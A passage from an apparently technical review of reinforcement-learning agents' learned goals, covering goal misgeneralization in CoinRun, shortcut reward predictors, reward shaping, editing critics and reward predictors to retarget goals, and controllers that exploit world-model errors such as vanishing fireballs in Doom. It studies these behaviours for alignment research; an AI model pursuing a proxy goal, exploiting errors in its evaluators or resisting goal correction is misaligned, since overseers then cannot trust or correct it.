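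Next, Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's average output on 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. Values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. Attribution maps highlighted the end wall at least as strongly as the coin. The maps are weaker evidence because the team found the sign of the attributions hard to interpret and looked only at their size.

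An engineer could have run the comparison on the critic and learned, without watching any games, that the coin had almost no effect on the agent's evaluations.

Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. The critic's value was highest when the agent stood just left of the wall, where the coin had usually been during training. An actor with the same preference would have stopped there, or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall 114 times and walked through it every time.

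The critic had apparently learned to value reaching the wall, while the actor had learned to move right. An engineer who read the critic would have correctly concluded that the agent had the wrong goal, but would have misidentified that goal and wrongly predicted what the agent would do at the wall. Training had not forced the actor and critic to agree, because the wall was solid and an agent that kept pushing right ended up beside it anyway. Langosco and colleagues point out that such a mismatch could cause misgeneralization even if the critic had learned the true value function.

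When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent ran past it far less often in the test levels, and more randomisation reduced this further. They did not report the critic's values for these agents, so it is unclear whether the critic and the actor came to agree.

A small amount of randomization may not be enough in other environments. In a maze game from the same paper, a mouse learned to go to the top right corner, where the cheese always was. When the researchers instead placed the cheese at random within a region around that corner, the mouse kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

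*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) explains why this can happen. Suppose that returns run from 0 to 1, that 2 per cent of training levels distinguish the true goal from a proxy, and that training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average return. Training may then end with a policy that pursues the proxy on every level. The paper proposes letting an adversary choose the levels on which the agent falls furthest short of the best policy. The adversary will then pick levels that distinguish the two goals for as long as the agent ignores the true one. In the paper's grid-world experiments, methods of this kind were more robust than training on randomly drawn levels, but did not always prevent misgeneralization.

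### Where a Dreamer agent's actor and evaluator came apart

No published study appears to have repeated the CoinRun critic test on a world-model agent. DreamerV3 also trains its actor with a critic, so it seems possible that the two would learn different goals there too. Its reward predictor could also predict reward at the end wall as if it were the coin.

Nijjer's experiments come closest, although the actor and the evaluator diverged because of forgetting, not a change in the environment. A DreamerV3 agent learned four grid-world tasks in sequence and kept all its earlier experience in the replay buffer. By the end, the actor had largely forgotten the second task, scoring 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25 in three runs against a pass mark of 0.6.

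The reward predictor had forgotten almost nothing. Nijjer measured the gap between its predictions at successful steps and at unrewarded ones. For the lost task, the final gap was 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01 times its size just after the agent learned that task. The predictor also predicted no reward in episodes where the weakened actor failed. It still scored success at the task correctly, although someone judging by the agent's behaviour would have concluded that the task was no longer one of its goals.

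The critic is harder to interpret. Its average value on states from earlier tasks rose from 0.84 to 0.91 during training, which Nijjer counts as retained knowledge. But a critic should estimate the return under the agent's current behaviour, and the actor had become worse at one of those tasks, so the high values may reflect the agent's past performance more than its current performance.

Nijjer also found that latent states shift during later training. When Nijjer froze an actor that had mastered one task and let the world model continue learning, the actor's scores on that task fell to 0.0, 0.0 and 0.07. Parts that kept training with the world model could follow the shift, at least if they learned from supervised targets as the reward predictor does. A saved copy of a reward predictor may therefore give meaningless numbers when attached to a later version of the agent.

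### Learned reward functions that compute something else

A reward predictor should be easier to interpret than a critic because its target does not depend on the actor's skill. Michaud and colleagues tested this in favourable conditions. They trained networks to predict the true reward from pixels, using recordings of an expert policy. DreamerV3 trains its reward predictor in a similar way, but with a latent state as input.

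In one grid world, a goal block appeared at random in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and the agent received 1 for covering it. To predict this reward correctly, a network would have to find the goal in the image before the move and check whether the agent covers it in the image after the move. The gradient maps showed that the trained network relied almost entirely on the second image. Michaud and colleagues suspected that it had learned a shortcut, giving 1 if no goal block was visible and 0 if one was. When they removed the goal, the output was close to 1. When they added a second goal and placed the agent on one of them, the output was close to 0, and with many goals it became negative.

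Agents were then trained in a world with a goal in both corners, where the learned reward function was badly wrong, giving about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 otherwise. Yet agents trained on it did almost exactly as well as agents trained on the true reward, presumably because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one. The same function would fail disastrously in a world with an object for deleting goal blocks, since an agent could earn the reward by deleting them all.

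In the Atari game Seaquest, the network mainly used the score display, which changes at the moment a reward arrives. In Breakout, the display updates one step late, and the network followed the ball instead. When Michaud and colleagues removed the display from both games, the Breakout predictions hardly changed, while the Seaquest predictions became much noisier. Even so, an agent trained on the noisy Seaquest predictions earned a return of 540, compared with 934 for one trained on the true reward.

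These methods can reveal what a reward function depends on, but they are poor at predicting how much a flaw will matter. Michaud and colleagues warn that the methods could give engineers a false sense of security, because a flawed reward function can still produce a map that looks sensible.

Another option is to represent the reward function in a form people can read directly, such as a decision tree. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) notes that this can reduce performance, and instead explains a trained reward function after the fact.

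### Different rewards, same best policy

Even a perfectly accurate reading of the numbers can mislead, because many reward functions lead to the same behaviour. The standard example is potential-based shaping. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward R with

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the move and s′ the state after it. Over a whole trajectory, the added terms cancel. The first step adds γΦ(s₁), and the second step, which the return discounts by γ, subtracts the same amount. Only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent's choices can't change its starting state. Every policy's value therefore shifts by −Φ(s) in state s, and the ranking of policies stays the same.

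Suppose there are two states, A and B, and the agent can stay or move at each step. Staying in B gives a reward of 1, and everything else gives 0. With γ = 0.9, the best policy is to go to B and stay there. Now suppose we apply shaping with Φ(A) = 0 and Φ(B) = 10.

| | Original | Shaped |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for staying in A | 0 | 0 |
| Reward for moving from A to B | 0 | 9 |
| Reward for staying in B | 1 | 0 |
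| Reward for moving from B to A | 0 | −10 |
| Value of A under the best policy | 9 | 9 |
| Value of B under the best policy | 10 | 0 |

The best policy is still to go to B and stay, but someone who saw only the shaped column might conclude that the agent's goal was to arrive in B, that being there was worthless, and that A was the better place to be.

Shaping preserves the differences in value between actions in the same state. In A, moving is worth 0.9 more than staying in both columns, and in B, staying is worth 1.9 more than leaving. The difference that trains DreamerV3's actor, Rₜ − vₜ, also stays the same once the critic has adjusted to the shaped rewards, because both terms shift by the same amount. To learn what an agent prefers, an engineer should therefore compare actions from one state before comparing the values of different states.

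The CoinRun result does not depend on this ambiguity. The game gives no reward before the coin, so any step to a lower-valued state is a loss by the critic's estimates. The agent took such a step each time it walked through the wall.

Shaping also creates less ambiguity for a reward predictor than for a reward function inferred from behaviour. The predictor is trained on observed rewards, so on familiar states it can't add shaping of its own without making errors, though it does reproduce any shaping the designers included. Reward functions learned from human judgements may contain shaping that nobody intended, because people tend to reward partial progress.

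Jenner and Gleave use the ambiguity to make reward functions easier to interpret. Since shaping does not change the best policy, they search for the potential Φ that makes a reward function easiest to read, either by pushing most rewards towards zero or by smoothing out changes between neighbouring steps. To test this, they took a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 1 at a goal square and altered the reward with three kinds of shaping, one of them random. The method recovered something close to the original reward each time.

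Simplification worked less well on reward functions that networks had learned from demonstrations or from preferences between pairs of trajectories. In the grid world, these remained hard to read. Jenner and Gleave infer that the networks had learned something other than a shaped version of the true reward, so whatever the search can't remove is probably error in the learned reward. In mountain car, a simple driving task, the simplified rewards were noisy but much clearer than the originals.

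The method is limited in practice because two reward functions with the same best policy may still produce different agents. Shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, and training often stops short of the best policy.

### What MuZero's latent states represent

An engineer who reads a predicted reward also needs to know which situation it refers to. DreamerV3's decoder can show the situation as an image, but MuZero's latent states only have to support predictions of reward, value and policy.

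Researchers describe this kind of model as value equivalent. According to *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023), a model is value equivalent for a set of policies and value functions if it correctly predicts the rewards over the next k steps plus the discounted value of the state the agent ends up in. It doesn't have to predict what that state looks like. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) uses the idea to explain MuZero's training. In the corridor, a latent state that held only the number of steps to the rewarded cell would be enough, but an engineer could not tell from it whether the model identified that cell by its position or its colour.

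MuZero does not fully achieve value equivalence either. He et al. trained 30 agents each on the control tasks Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, and 20 on Breakout. They compared the rewards the learned model predicted for action sequences with the rewards from the real environment. Predictions were close to perfect over a step or two but got worse over longer sequences, even for the agent's own usual behaviour. Errors were also larger for action sequences that the agent was unlikely to choose. A safety check would often involve unusual plans, for which the model's scores are least reliable.

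To see how well the model alone could guide a search, He and colleagues removed the policy's suggestions and replaced the critic's estimates with random play inside the model. The search still worked to some extent on Cart Pole but failed completely on Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the policy's suggestions, the search stayed closer to actions that the model could predict well.

*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) reports that adding a decoder to MuZero and training it to reconstruct observations left performance about the same across five environments. In *Demystifying MuZero Planning* (2024), Guei, Ju and colleagues did this for Go, Gomoku and three Atari games to see what the latent states contained. Playing strength rose slightly in the two board games. In Atari, the score rose from 3,733 to 4,529 in Ms. Pacman, fell a little in Breakout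 and barely changed in Pong.

The decoded board positions were mostly accurate. The Atari images had the right outlines but often lost small moving objects, including the ball in Breakout, and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry. Images were worse for situations from early in training, which the final agent rarely met. They also got worse as the model imagined further ahead, and in Atari they declined sharply beyond the five steps that MuZero's training covers. MuZero still played well, and Guei and colleagues conclude that its search corrects many of the model's errors. An imagined Atari sequence can therefore help MuZero choose a good move even if it poorly predicts what the agent will do. Training with a decoder also changes the latent states, so these images may not show what the original MuZero represents.

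### Probes and circuits in Dreamer-type agents

DreamerV3's reconstructions make its latent states easier to examine, but the reward predictor could respond to something in the latent state that the decoder renders faintly or not at all. The decoded image can also be wrong. *Learning Robust Dynamics through Variational Sparse Gating* (2022) gave the earlier DreamerV2 15 frames of a scene and had it imagine the next 35, and in some of the decoded futures an object changed colour.

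Some newer variants have dropped the decoder. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) compares DreamerV3 with NE-Dreamer, which predicts the encoder's output for the next image, and R2-Dreamer, which aligns the latent state with the encoder's output for the current one. Both variants keep Dreamer's actor and critic, so an engineer can still query the scores but must train a separate decoder to turn an imagined future into pictures.

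Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, measured how closely imagined latent states follow real ones. They recorded 1,000 episodes of random actions in each of three simple control tasks and had each world model imagine the results of those actions. They then scored the imagined latent states against the ones the model's encoder produced from the real observations, on a scale where a perfect model would score 100 per cent.

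On CartPole, a task of swinging up and balancing a pole, the scores after ten steps were:

| Agent | Given exact positions and speeds | Given images |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% |

Both agents could solve tasks even when their imagined states were very inaccurate, so good performance does not show that an imagined future is reliable enough to inspect. These scores may be lower than they would be for the agent's usual behaviour, because random actions lead to situations the agent would seldom visit.

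Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also used probes, which are small networks trained to recover one fact from a frozen latent state. They reported each probe's error as a percentage of the error of a probe trained on shuffled answers. In most conditions, errors were 0 to 7 per cent for positions and 3 to 22 per cent for speeds, with larger speed errors for agents that learned from images. An engineer could use a probe to check whether the latent state contains the position of a coin. If it does, the information is available to the reward predictor, but the predictor may not use it.

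Sobotka (2025), in *Reverse-Engineering Memory in DreamerV3*, found small circuits that store and use memories. Some retained full task performance with as little as 0.16 per cent of the original parameters. Editing the agent through these circuits changed its behaviour as intended 90 per cent of the time on average. These results suggest that parts of a Dreamer agent outside the reward predictor and critic may also be compact enough to study.

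Sparse autoencoders break a network's internal activity into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at a time, in the hope that each corresponds to something a person can name. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) trained them on the current, imagined and action-related activity of robot-control models that predict future observations along with their actions. Some features gave evidence about later states or actions across many episodes. These models are not Dreamer agents, and the features describe the models' predictions rather than how they score them. An engineer could apply the same method to the layers of a reward predictor or critic, and use hand-made scenes, as Michaud and colleagues did, to check whether a feature that seems to represent the coin changes the predicted reward.

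## Changing the goal by changing the reward predictor or critic

If an engineer swaps in a correct reward predictor for one that predicted reward for the wrong thing, a trained DreamerV3 agent will act as before until imagination training resumes. Even then, its actor will learn from returns that consist mostly of the old critic's estimates. A planner such as TD-MPC2 may respond at its next action, but only through the rewards predicted for the few steps that it imagines.

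### Why a planner may keep the old goal

Take a planner that imagines three steps ahead (H = 3) with γ = 0.99. It learned its task when object A gave reward, so its critic gives a value of 10 to states near A and 0 to states near another object, B. The engineer edits the reward predictor so that B pays 1 per step and A pays nothing. With both objects in reach, the agent compares two plans:

- Plan A: 0 + 0 + 0 + 0.99³ × 10 = 9.70
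- Plan B: 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + 0.99³ × 0 = 2.97

The agent still goes to A. If the critic keeps giving B a value of 0, the agent will keep going to A until the value near A falls below about 3.06 (2.97 / 0.99³). The reward predictor now reflects the new goal, but the critic still reflects the old one, and plan A's score comes entirely from the critic.

If the planner used a longer horizon of ten steps, plan B would collect 9.56 in predicted rewards and plan A 9.04, so the edit would work without retraining. The world model would then have to be accurate over ten steps, though.

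Further training alone does not correct the critic. TD-MPC2 trains both its critic and its reward predictor on stored rewards, so if those rewards still credit A, training will keep A's value at 10 and return the reward predictor to its old predictions. The same is true of DreamerV3. The engineer also has to change the stored rewards.

Even then, the speed of the change depends on what the agent has experienced. Suppose that each round of training replaces the value of a place with the reward there plus 0.99 times the old value, as happens if the policy prior keeps the agent in place. A's value shrinks by 1 per cent per round, while B's rises towards 100, the discounted return from a reward of 1 per step forever.

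| Critic | Value near A | Value near B | Score of plan A | Score of plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just after the edit | 10 | 0 | 9.70 | 2.97 |
| 7 rounds, experience of both places | 9.32 | 6.79 | 9.04 | 9.56 |
| 7 rounds, experience of A only | 9.32 | 0 | 9.04 | 2.97 |
| 118 rounds, experience of A only | 3.05 | 0 | 2.96 | 2.97 |

When the agent has stored experience of both places, it switches after 7 rounds, mostly because B's value rises. Without any experience of B, it takes 118 rounds. A real network would generalise between places, so the exact numbers mean little, but the agent will be slow to adopt a goal that its experience hardly covers.

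The engineer could edit the critic instead, since it contributes most of the score. Raising the value near B to 100 would change the next action if B were close. From farther away, the planner would evaluate only states on the way to B, and these need correct values too. A state 20 steps from B should have a value of about 82. Setting all these values by hand would mean doing the work of training the critic, so in practice it is better to change the reward.

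### Relabelling and retraining

Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, set out the full procedure for a Dreamer agent:

1. Apply the new reward function to the stored experience, replacing any old rewards.
2. Fit a reward predictor to the new labels.
3. Train a new critic and a new actor in imagination, using the new predictor.
4. Run the agent, and if necessary add its new episodes to the stored experience and repeat.

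If the new task ends episodes under different conditions, the continue predictor needs the same treatment. The agent takes no action in the real environment until step 4, so the retraining itself can't break anything. But it does require working out the new reward for old experience, which is easy if the log includes object positions and harder if it holds only images.

Experiments without relabelling show why the first step matters. *The LoCA Regret* (2020) introduced a test of how quickly an agent adapts to a local change, modelled on neuroscience experiments for detecting planning in humans and animals. Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* and ran it on DreamerV2 and on PlaNet, an earlier agent that plans with a similar world model.

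The agent controls a simulated arm and can reach for two targets. At first one target gives a reward of 4 and the other gives 2. Then the first target's reward drops to 1, and for a while the agent always starts inside a zone around that target and can't leave it. An agent that uses its world model well should infer that the other target is now the better choice from almost everywhere outside the zone. Neither DreamerV2 nor PlaNet did this.

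The researchers plotted DreamerV2's reward predictions to find out why. When the agent kept its old experience, the predictor kept overestimating the reward at the changed target. When the researchers cleared the replay buffer and refilled it with 50 random episodes, the predictor got that target right but stopped predicting the rewards elsewhere correctly. Relabelling avoids both errors because it corrects the old experience without discarding it, but it was not possible here because the agent was not told that the reward had changed.

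Wan and colleagues isolated the critic's part in this with a smaller experiment, in which they gave three simple planning agents the same kind of change in a grid world. All three had learned the original task about equally well, but only one adapted. It kept recomputing the values of squares picked at random from the whole grid. Another used the same kind of model but updated only the value of the square it was standing on. The old values stayed in place everywhere else, and the agent mostly moved back and forth without reaching either goal. MuZero had also failed the original test, and Wan and colleagues think this is partly because it updates values only for states along the paths it has taken.

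*Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) later showed that DreamerV2 could adapt if the agent discarded old experience only in the neighbourhood of new experience. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) reports that Dreamer agents with partial models, each covering only part of the environment, adapted faster still. Their reward predictions moved to about 1 for the changed target and stayed at about 2 for the other.

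### Reusing a world model for a new reward

Sekar and colleagues tested the whole procedure on 20 simulated control tasks with image input. Their agent, Plan2Explore, first explored without any reward. It trained five small networks to predict the next observation's features and sought out situations where their predictions disagreed, which indicates that the model still has something to learn there. The researchers then supplied a reward function, used it to relabel the experience, and trained a new actor and critic in imagination. Without further interaction with the environment, the agent performed nearly as well as a Dreamer agent that had received the task reward throughout, and it did better on one task, making a one-legged robot hop.

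The Plan2Explore experiments also tested whether a world model could be reused after a Dreamer agent had trained only on making a simulated cheetah run forward. When retrained in imagination to run backward or flip in either direction, the agent did about as badly as one whose data came from random actions. Plan2Explore did better on all three tasks. Dreamer and Plan2Explore had the same architecture, so the difference came from the data they had collected. The Dreamer agent had collected almost no data on running backward, so its world model hadn't learned enough about it to train the agent in imagination.

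Newer studies broadly agree. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* compares 24 ways of exploring without a task reward, all in Dreamer-type agents. On 25 control tasks with measurements of the agent's own body as input, many of these methods produced agents that matched one trained on the task reward. In Craftax, an image-based survival game in which some tools are needed to make others, the best method reached 51 per cent of the performance of an agent trained on the task reward, without further practice.

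In the same study, the researchers then kept the world model and stored experience, replaced the actor, critic and reward predictor with untrained ones, and let the agent practice Craftax for only 500,000 steps. The best pretrained agent scored 15.8, while an agent trained from scratch scored 5.9 and needed about 3.1 million steps to reach 15.8. A good world model is therefore worth keeping when the goal changes, even if it doesn't fully cover the new goal.

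The effect of more training in imagination differed between tasks. In Craftax, raising the number of updates from 5,000 to 50,000 improved the agent's play before it had practised the task, but worsened its later learning. At 500,000 updates, the early benefit disappeared and later learning suffered badly. The researchers suggest that the model imagined familiar situations well and new ones poorly, so the actor became committed to the familiar ones. On a simulated walking robot, more imagination training helped throughout.

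Some researchers now plan for this reuse from the start. *InDRiVE* (2025) trains a world model for driving without any task reward and adds the reward predictor only in a second phase. *Dream to Remember* (2026) adapts robot policies to one task after another. For each task, a small classifier provides the reward by predicting from a frozen world model's latent state whether the robot has finished. The team built no such classifier for another world model, A2World, because they judged it too inaccurate to optimise a policy inside it.

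Changing Dreamer 4's task input changes its goal without retraining, but only to another of its 20 Minecraft tasks. A new task would need labelled recordings and another round of training. That round could take fairly little compute, since Hafner and colleagues found that updating the whole network during imagination training, instead of only the policy and value heads, brought only small additional gains.

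### A reward that people can write down

In *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models*, Tamassia, De Smet and Marra (2026) report the least encouraging evidence on relabelling. They trained DreamerV3 on five small tasks, such as walking to a fixed goal in a building with four rooms. Then they moved the goal to the opposite side of the map, relabelled the stored experience, and trained new reward and continue predictors and a new actor and critic. The agent failed on all five new tasks. When they let the entire world model keep learning as well, the agent succeeded only on the smallest task.

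This result is weaker evidence about relabelling than it first appears, because DreamerV3 had not reliably learned the original task in two of the five cases. The trained agent also had little reason to go to the new goal, so the relabelled experience may have contained few rewarded steps. Still, an engineer who followed the standard procedure would have ended up with an agent that did not pursue the corrected goal.

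An alternative is to change the reward predictor's input. A small network reads a few named facts from the latent state, such as the agent's coordinates, and a written rule computes the reward from those facts alone. If the goal is the square (2, 5), the predicted reward is the probability that x is 2 multiplied by the probability that y is 5. To move the goal, the engineer changes two numbers in the rule, without relabeling any data.

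A new critic and actor trained in imagination on the changed rule adapted to all five tasks almost immediately, provided the network had learned the facts from correct labels for every state it visited. Tamassia and colleagues also tested the agent without retraining, using a tree search that scored plans by the new reward and had no critic. It succeeded in 75.6 per cent of trials. The same search with a perfect simulator in place of the learned model succeeded in 79.3 per cent, so the world model's errors reduced success only slightly.

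The missing critic mattered more. In the larger of two grid worlds, the search always reached goals at short and medium distances but reached the farthest ones in only 22 per cent of trials. Removing the critic removes the old goal from the planner, but also leaves the agent without guidance about anything beyond its search.

The method works only if the engineer can express the goal in the chosen facts and the network predicts those facts correctly. If only part of the map is labelled, the network can learn to predict a labelled location when the agent is somewhere else, and a rule that rewards that location would then give reward in the wrong place.

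### Asking people about imagined behaviour

People can judge examples of behaviour even when nobody can write the reward as a rule. Usually the agent has to produce those examples by acting, which is a problem if some of them are dangerous. In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) introduce ReQueST (reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization), which uses the world model to generate the examples instead.

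ReQueST trains a world model on experience collected without a task, then searches for imagined trajectories that would make useful questions. There are four kinds:

- trajectories on which several copies of the reward predictor disagree
- trajectories with the highest predicted reward, which may reveal behaviour that the predictor wrongly likes
- trajectories with the lowest predicted reward, which help it learn what is unsafe
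- trajectories unlike any that the person has labelled so far

A person marks each step as good, neutral or unsafe, and the reward predictor trains on these labels. This repeats until the person is satisfied, and then the agent starts acting.

In a two-dimensional navigation task, the agent trained near the goal and then started from the opposite corner, beside a trap. Methods that asked for feedback only on behaviour the agent had carried out never learned of the trap, and their agents failed 75 per cent of the time. With ReQueST, the reward predictor classified every unsafe state correctly and the agent never entered one. Programs that always answered correctly stood in for people in these experiments, so the results show how well the questions work but not how well people would answer them.

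The search for questions maximises J(τ) + λ ln p(τ), where J(τ) measures how useful the trajectory τ would be as a question and p(τ) is its probability under the world model. A high λ keeps the questions realistic. In a car-racing game, the search worked best when it allowed only trajectories that were possible under the world model. In the navigation task, Reddy and colleagues had to set λ to 0, since a realistic trajectory from the training corner would rarely reach the trap. The most informative questions may therefore involve situations where the world model is least reliable.

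*Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (Rahtz, Varma et al., 2022) tested ReQueST again, this time with real people. The agent had to eat three apples in a 3D arena without falling off the edge. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the world model, and 10 hours judging imagined video clips by drawing a curve of how good each moment was. The trained agent ate two of the three apples on average. A conventional agent trained on the true reward ate all three, but fell off more than 900 times while learning. Even with the contractors' falls counted, ReQueST led to 3 to 20 times fewer accidents than conventional training.

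This agent also had no critic. It imagined 128 random trajectories of 100 steps, chose the one with the highest predicted return and carried out the first half before planning again. A corrected reward predictor would therefore change its behaviour the next time it planned, because it had no old value estimates to overwrite.

The results also depended heavily on which clips people saw. Only about 10 of the first 500 clips showed the agent eating an apple. When the researchers asked for simple labels instead of curves, the predictor had almost no examples of success to learn from, and the agent barely managed to eat one apple. Curves gave more information because they also rated the approach to an apple. These human judgements were accurate but left out part of the goal. An agent that maximised the curves would have stood beside the apple forever, so the researchers added a hand-written bonus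 for eating it.

Rahtz and colleagues list further conditions. The contractors had to explore enough of the arena for the world model to cover it, which would be harder if only a few experts could do the task safely, as with flying a helicopter. People also have to recognise danger, and a future system might cause harm that no viewer would notice. Some situations become dangerous without warning. For example, a robot carrying a porcelain cup over a stone floor becomes unsafe the moment it opens its gripper.

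### Separate predictors for costs

A reward predictor that represents both the task and its dangers combines them in one number, so an engineer who changes one may disturb the other. Some agents keep them separate. In *SafeDreamer* (2023), a Dreamer agent, the environment returns a reward and a cost at each step, and one critic estimates future reward while another estimates future cost.

A single weight, called a Lagrangian multiplier, connects the two critics. In the standard form of this method, the agent maximises its expected reward minus the weight times its expected cost. The designers set a limit on the cost according to how much harm is acceptable, and training raises the weight while the cost is above the limit and lowers it when the cost is below. Suppose a fast route has a return of 10 and a cost of 3, and a slow route has a return of 6 and no cost. At a weight of 1, the fast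 route scores 7 and the slow route 6, so the agent prefers the fast route. At a weight of 2, the fast route scores only 4, so the agent prefers the slow route.

This makes the constraint easier to inspect and change than a penalty included in the reward. But the cost critic, like the reward critic, can be out of date. If an engineer marks a new area as dangerous, the cost critic will still predict no cost there until it has retrained. *SafeDreamer* can choose actions with either its actor or an online planner that uses both reward and cost. The planner could account for the new danger within its horizon, while the actor would not respond to it until its own retraining.

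### Retargeting the search

In the essay *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth proposes a more general version of editing a planner's reward predictor. If a trained system contains a general process that searches for ways to reach a goal, people with good enough tools for reading the network's internals could "just retarget the search". They would find the part that specifies the goal and change it to specify a different one, leaving the system's knowledge and abilities in place.

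The proposal requires a search process that is separate from its goal and an internal representation of the new goal that the search can use. It also assumes that the system does not resist the change. TD-MPC2 and MuZero meet the search requirement because their programmers wrote the search. DreamerV3's actor might have learned to do something like a search internally, but nobody has shown that it does, and an engineer would have to find that search before changing its goal.

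A separate search may still depend on parts that serve only the old goal. The chess program Stockfish combines a search with rules for estimating who is winning. Someone who wanted it to keep as many pawns as possible could reuse the search, but not the estimates or the table of solved endgames. TD-MPC2's critic and policy prior are also tied to the old goal, as is MuZero's policy, which guides its search. With 50 simulations per move, MuZero's search may never try a move to which the policy gives a very low probability, even if that move leads straight to the new goal.

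This matters more when a system searches less. If a network compares only ten plans, most of its skill lies in proposing them, and changing the goal only lets it pick the best of ten plans made for the old goal. Fully retargeting such a system requires retraining whatever proposes the plans, which again requires relevant experience.

The goal representation is the harder requirement. Tamassia and colleagues met it by choosing the facts in advance and training a network to output them. This works for the position of a box, but MuZero's latent state may contain no information about an object that never affected the old reward. For a goal such as avoiding harm to people, an engineer would need to find a feature that tracks harm in situations the agent has never encountered, and check that the search still uses it as intended when the plans become unusual.

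## How optimisation exploits errors in the critic and the model

A planner that compares hundreds of plans acts on the one with the highest score. A plan can score highly because it is good or because the critic, the reward predictor or the world model overrates it, and the score alone doesn't distinguish the two. An actor that trains on imagined returns has the same problem, so more optimisation tends to find both better behaviour and larger errors.

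### Why the best-looking plan is usually overrated

Suppose a planner compares 100 plans that are all truly worth 0, and its estimate of each plan's value has a random error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The planner chooses the plan with the highest estimate, which will average about 2.5 even though the plan is worth 0. The average overestimate is about 1.5 with 10 plans and about 3.0 with 512, the size of one TD-MPC2 batch.

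Searching is still worthwhile if the errors are equally large everywhere. Suppose the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking of 100 plans then has an estimated value of about 3.5 and a true value of about 1.8. That plan is much better than one picked at random.

Optimisation does damage when errors are larger for unfamiliar plans, as they usually are in learned networks. For example, a planner might compare 50 familiar plans, each truly worth 1 and estimated with an error of about 0.1, with 50 unfamiliar plans, each truly worth 0 and estimated with an error of about 1. The highest estimate would be about 1.2 among the familiar plans and 2.2 among the unfamiliar ones, so the planner would pick a worthless plan more than 99 per cent of the time. With only one plan of each kind, it would make this mistake about 16 per cent of the time, so a wider search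 makes the outcome worse here.

Selection also biases the critic in agents that train it on the highest estimated value among the next actions. If four actions are all worth 0 and their estimates have errors of typical size 1, the highest estimate averages about 1, and this overestimate becomes part of the training target for the previous state. The error then spreads to earlier states, with more added at each step. If each step adds a bias of b, the total can approach b/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so at γ = 0.99 a bias of 0.1 per step can grow to 10.

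The critics in DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 estimate the return from the actor's choices, without taking a maximum over actions. But the actor learns to prefer actions the critics rate highly, so the selection that biases estimates upward happens in the actor. TD-MPC2 counters this bias by using the lower of two critics' estimates in its targets. If the two critics had independent, normally distributed errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the lower estimate would be about 0.56 too low on average. Depending on the task, using the lower estimate may cancel the upward bias, only reduce it, or overcorrect.

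### Tricks that worked only in a dream

*Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) gave an early demonstration of this in the video game Doom. The agent stands in a room while monsters on the far side shoot fireballs at it. Its score is the number of time steps it survives, up to 2,100, and an average above 750 counts as solving the task.

They recorded episodes of random play and trained a world model to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. Then they trained a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside that model. The agent had no critic, and it needed no reward predictor because survival was the only reward. The controller could therefore exploit only errors in the world model.

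In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that stopped the imagined monsters from firing at all in some episodes. When a fireball did begin to form, the controller could make it vanish by moving in a particular way. These tricks do not work in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber attribute them partly to giving the controller the world model's hidden state as input, which they compare to giving a player access to the game engine's memory.

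Their remedy was to make the dream less predictable. A temperature setting controls how random the world model's predictions are. They trained a controller at each of several temperatures and then tested it in the real game:

| Temperature | Score in the dream | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

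A random policy scored 210 in the real game, slightly more than the controllers trained in the two most predictable dreams. At a temperature of 0.10 the imagined monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so almost any policy would have earned a near-perfect score there. This failure differs from the vanishing fireballs because the world model omitted an important event, and the controller did not need to find an exploit.

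Raising the temperature brought the fireballs back and made the controller's tricks unreliable, but too high a temperature made the dream too hard to learn from. The best setting, 1.15, produced a controller that scored higher in the real game than in its dream. Dream scores can't identify the best temperature because they fall as the dream gets harder, so Ha and Schmidhuber needed tests in the real game to find it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) also describes this case.

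### Overestimation in TD-MPC2

In TD-MPC2, the critic is the main suspect. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *TD-M(PC)²*, measured how far its estimates were from the truth. Because the critic rates the policy prior and not the planner, Lin and colleagues ran the policy prior alone for 100 episodes, averaged the discounted returns, and compared them with the critic's estimate at the start of an episode. The results are averages over three training runs:

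| Task | Action dimensions | Overestimate | Estimate divided by true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper-Stand (a one-legged robot stands up) | 4 | 15% | 1.2 |
| Dog-Trot | 36 | 231% | 3.3 |
| Humanoid slide (walking up and down slopes) | 61 | 746% | 8.5 |
| Humanoid run | 61 | 2,159% | 22.6 |

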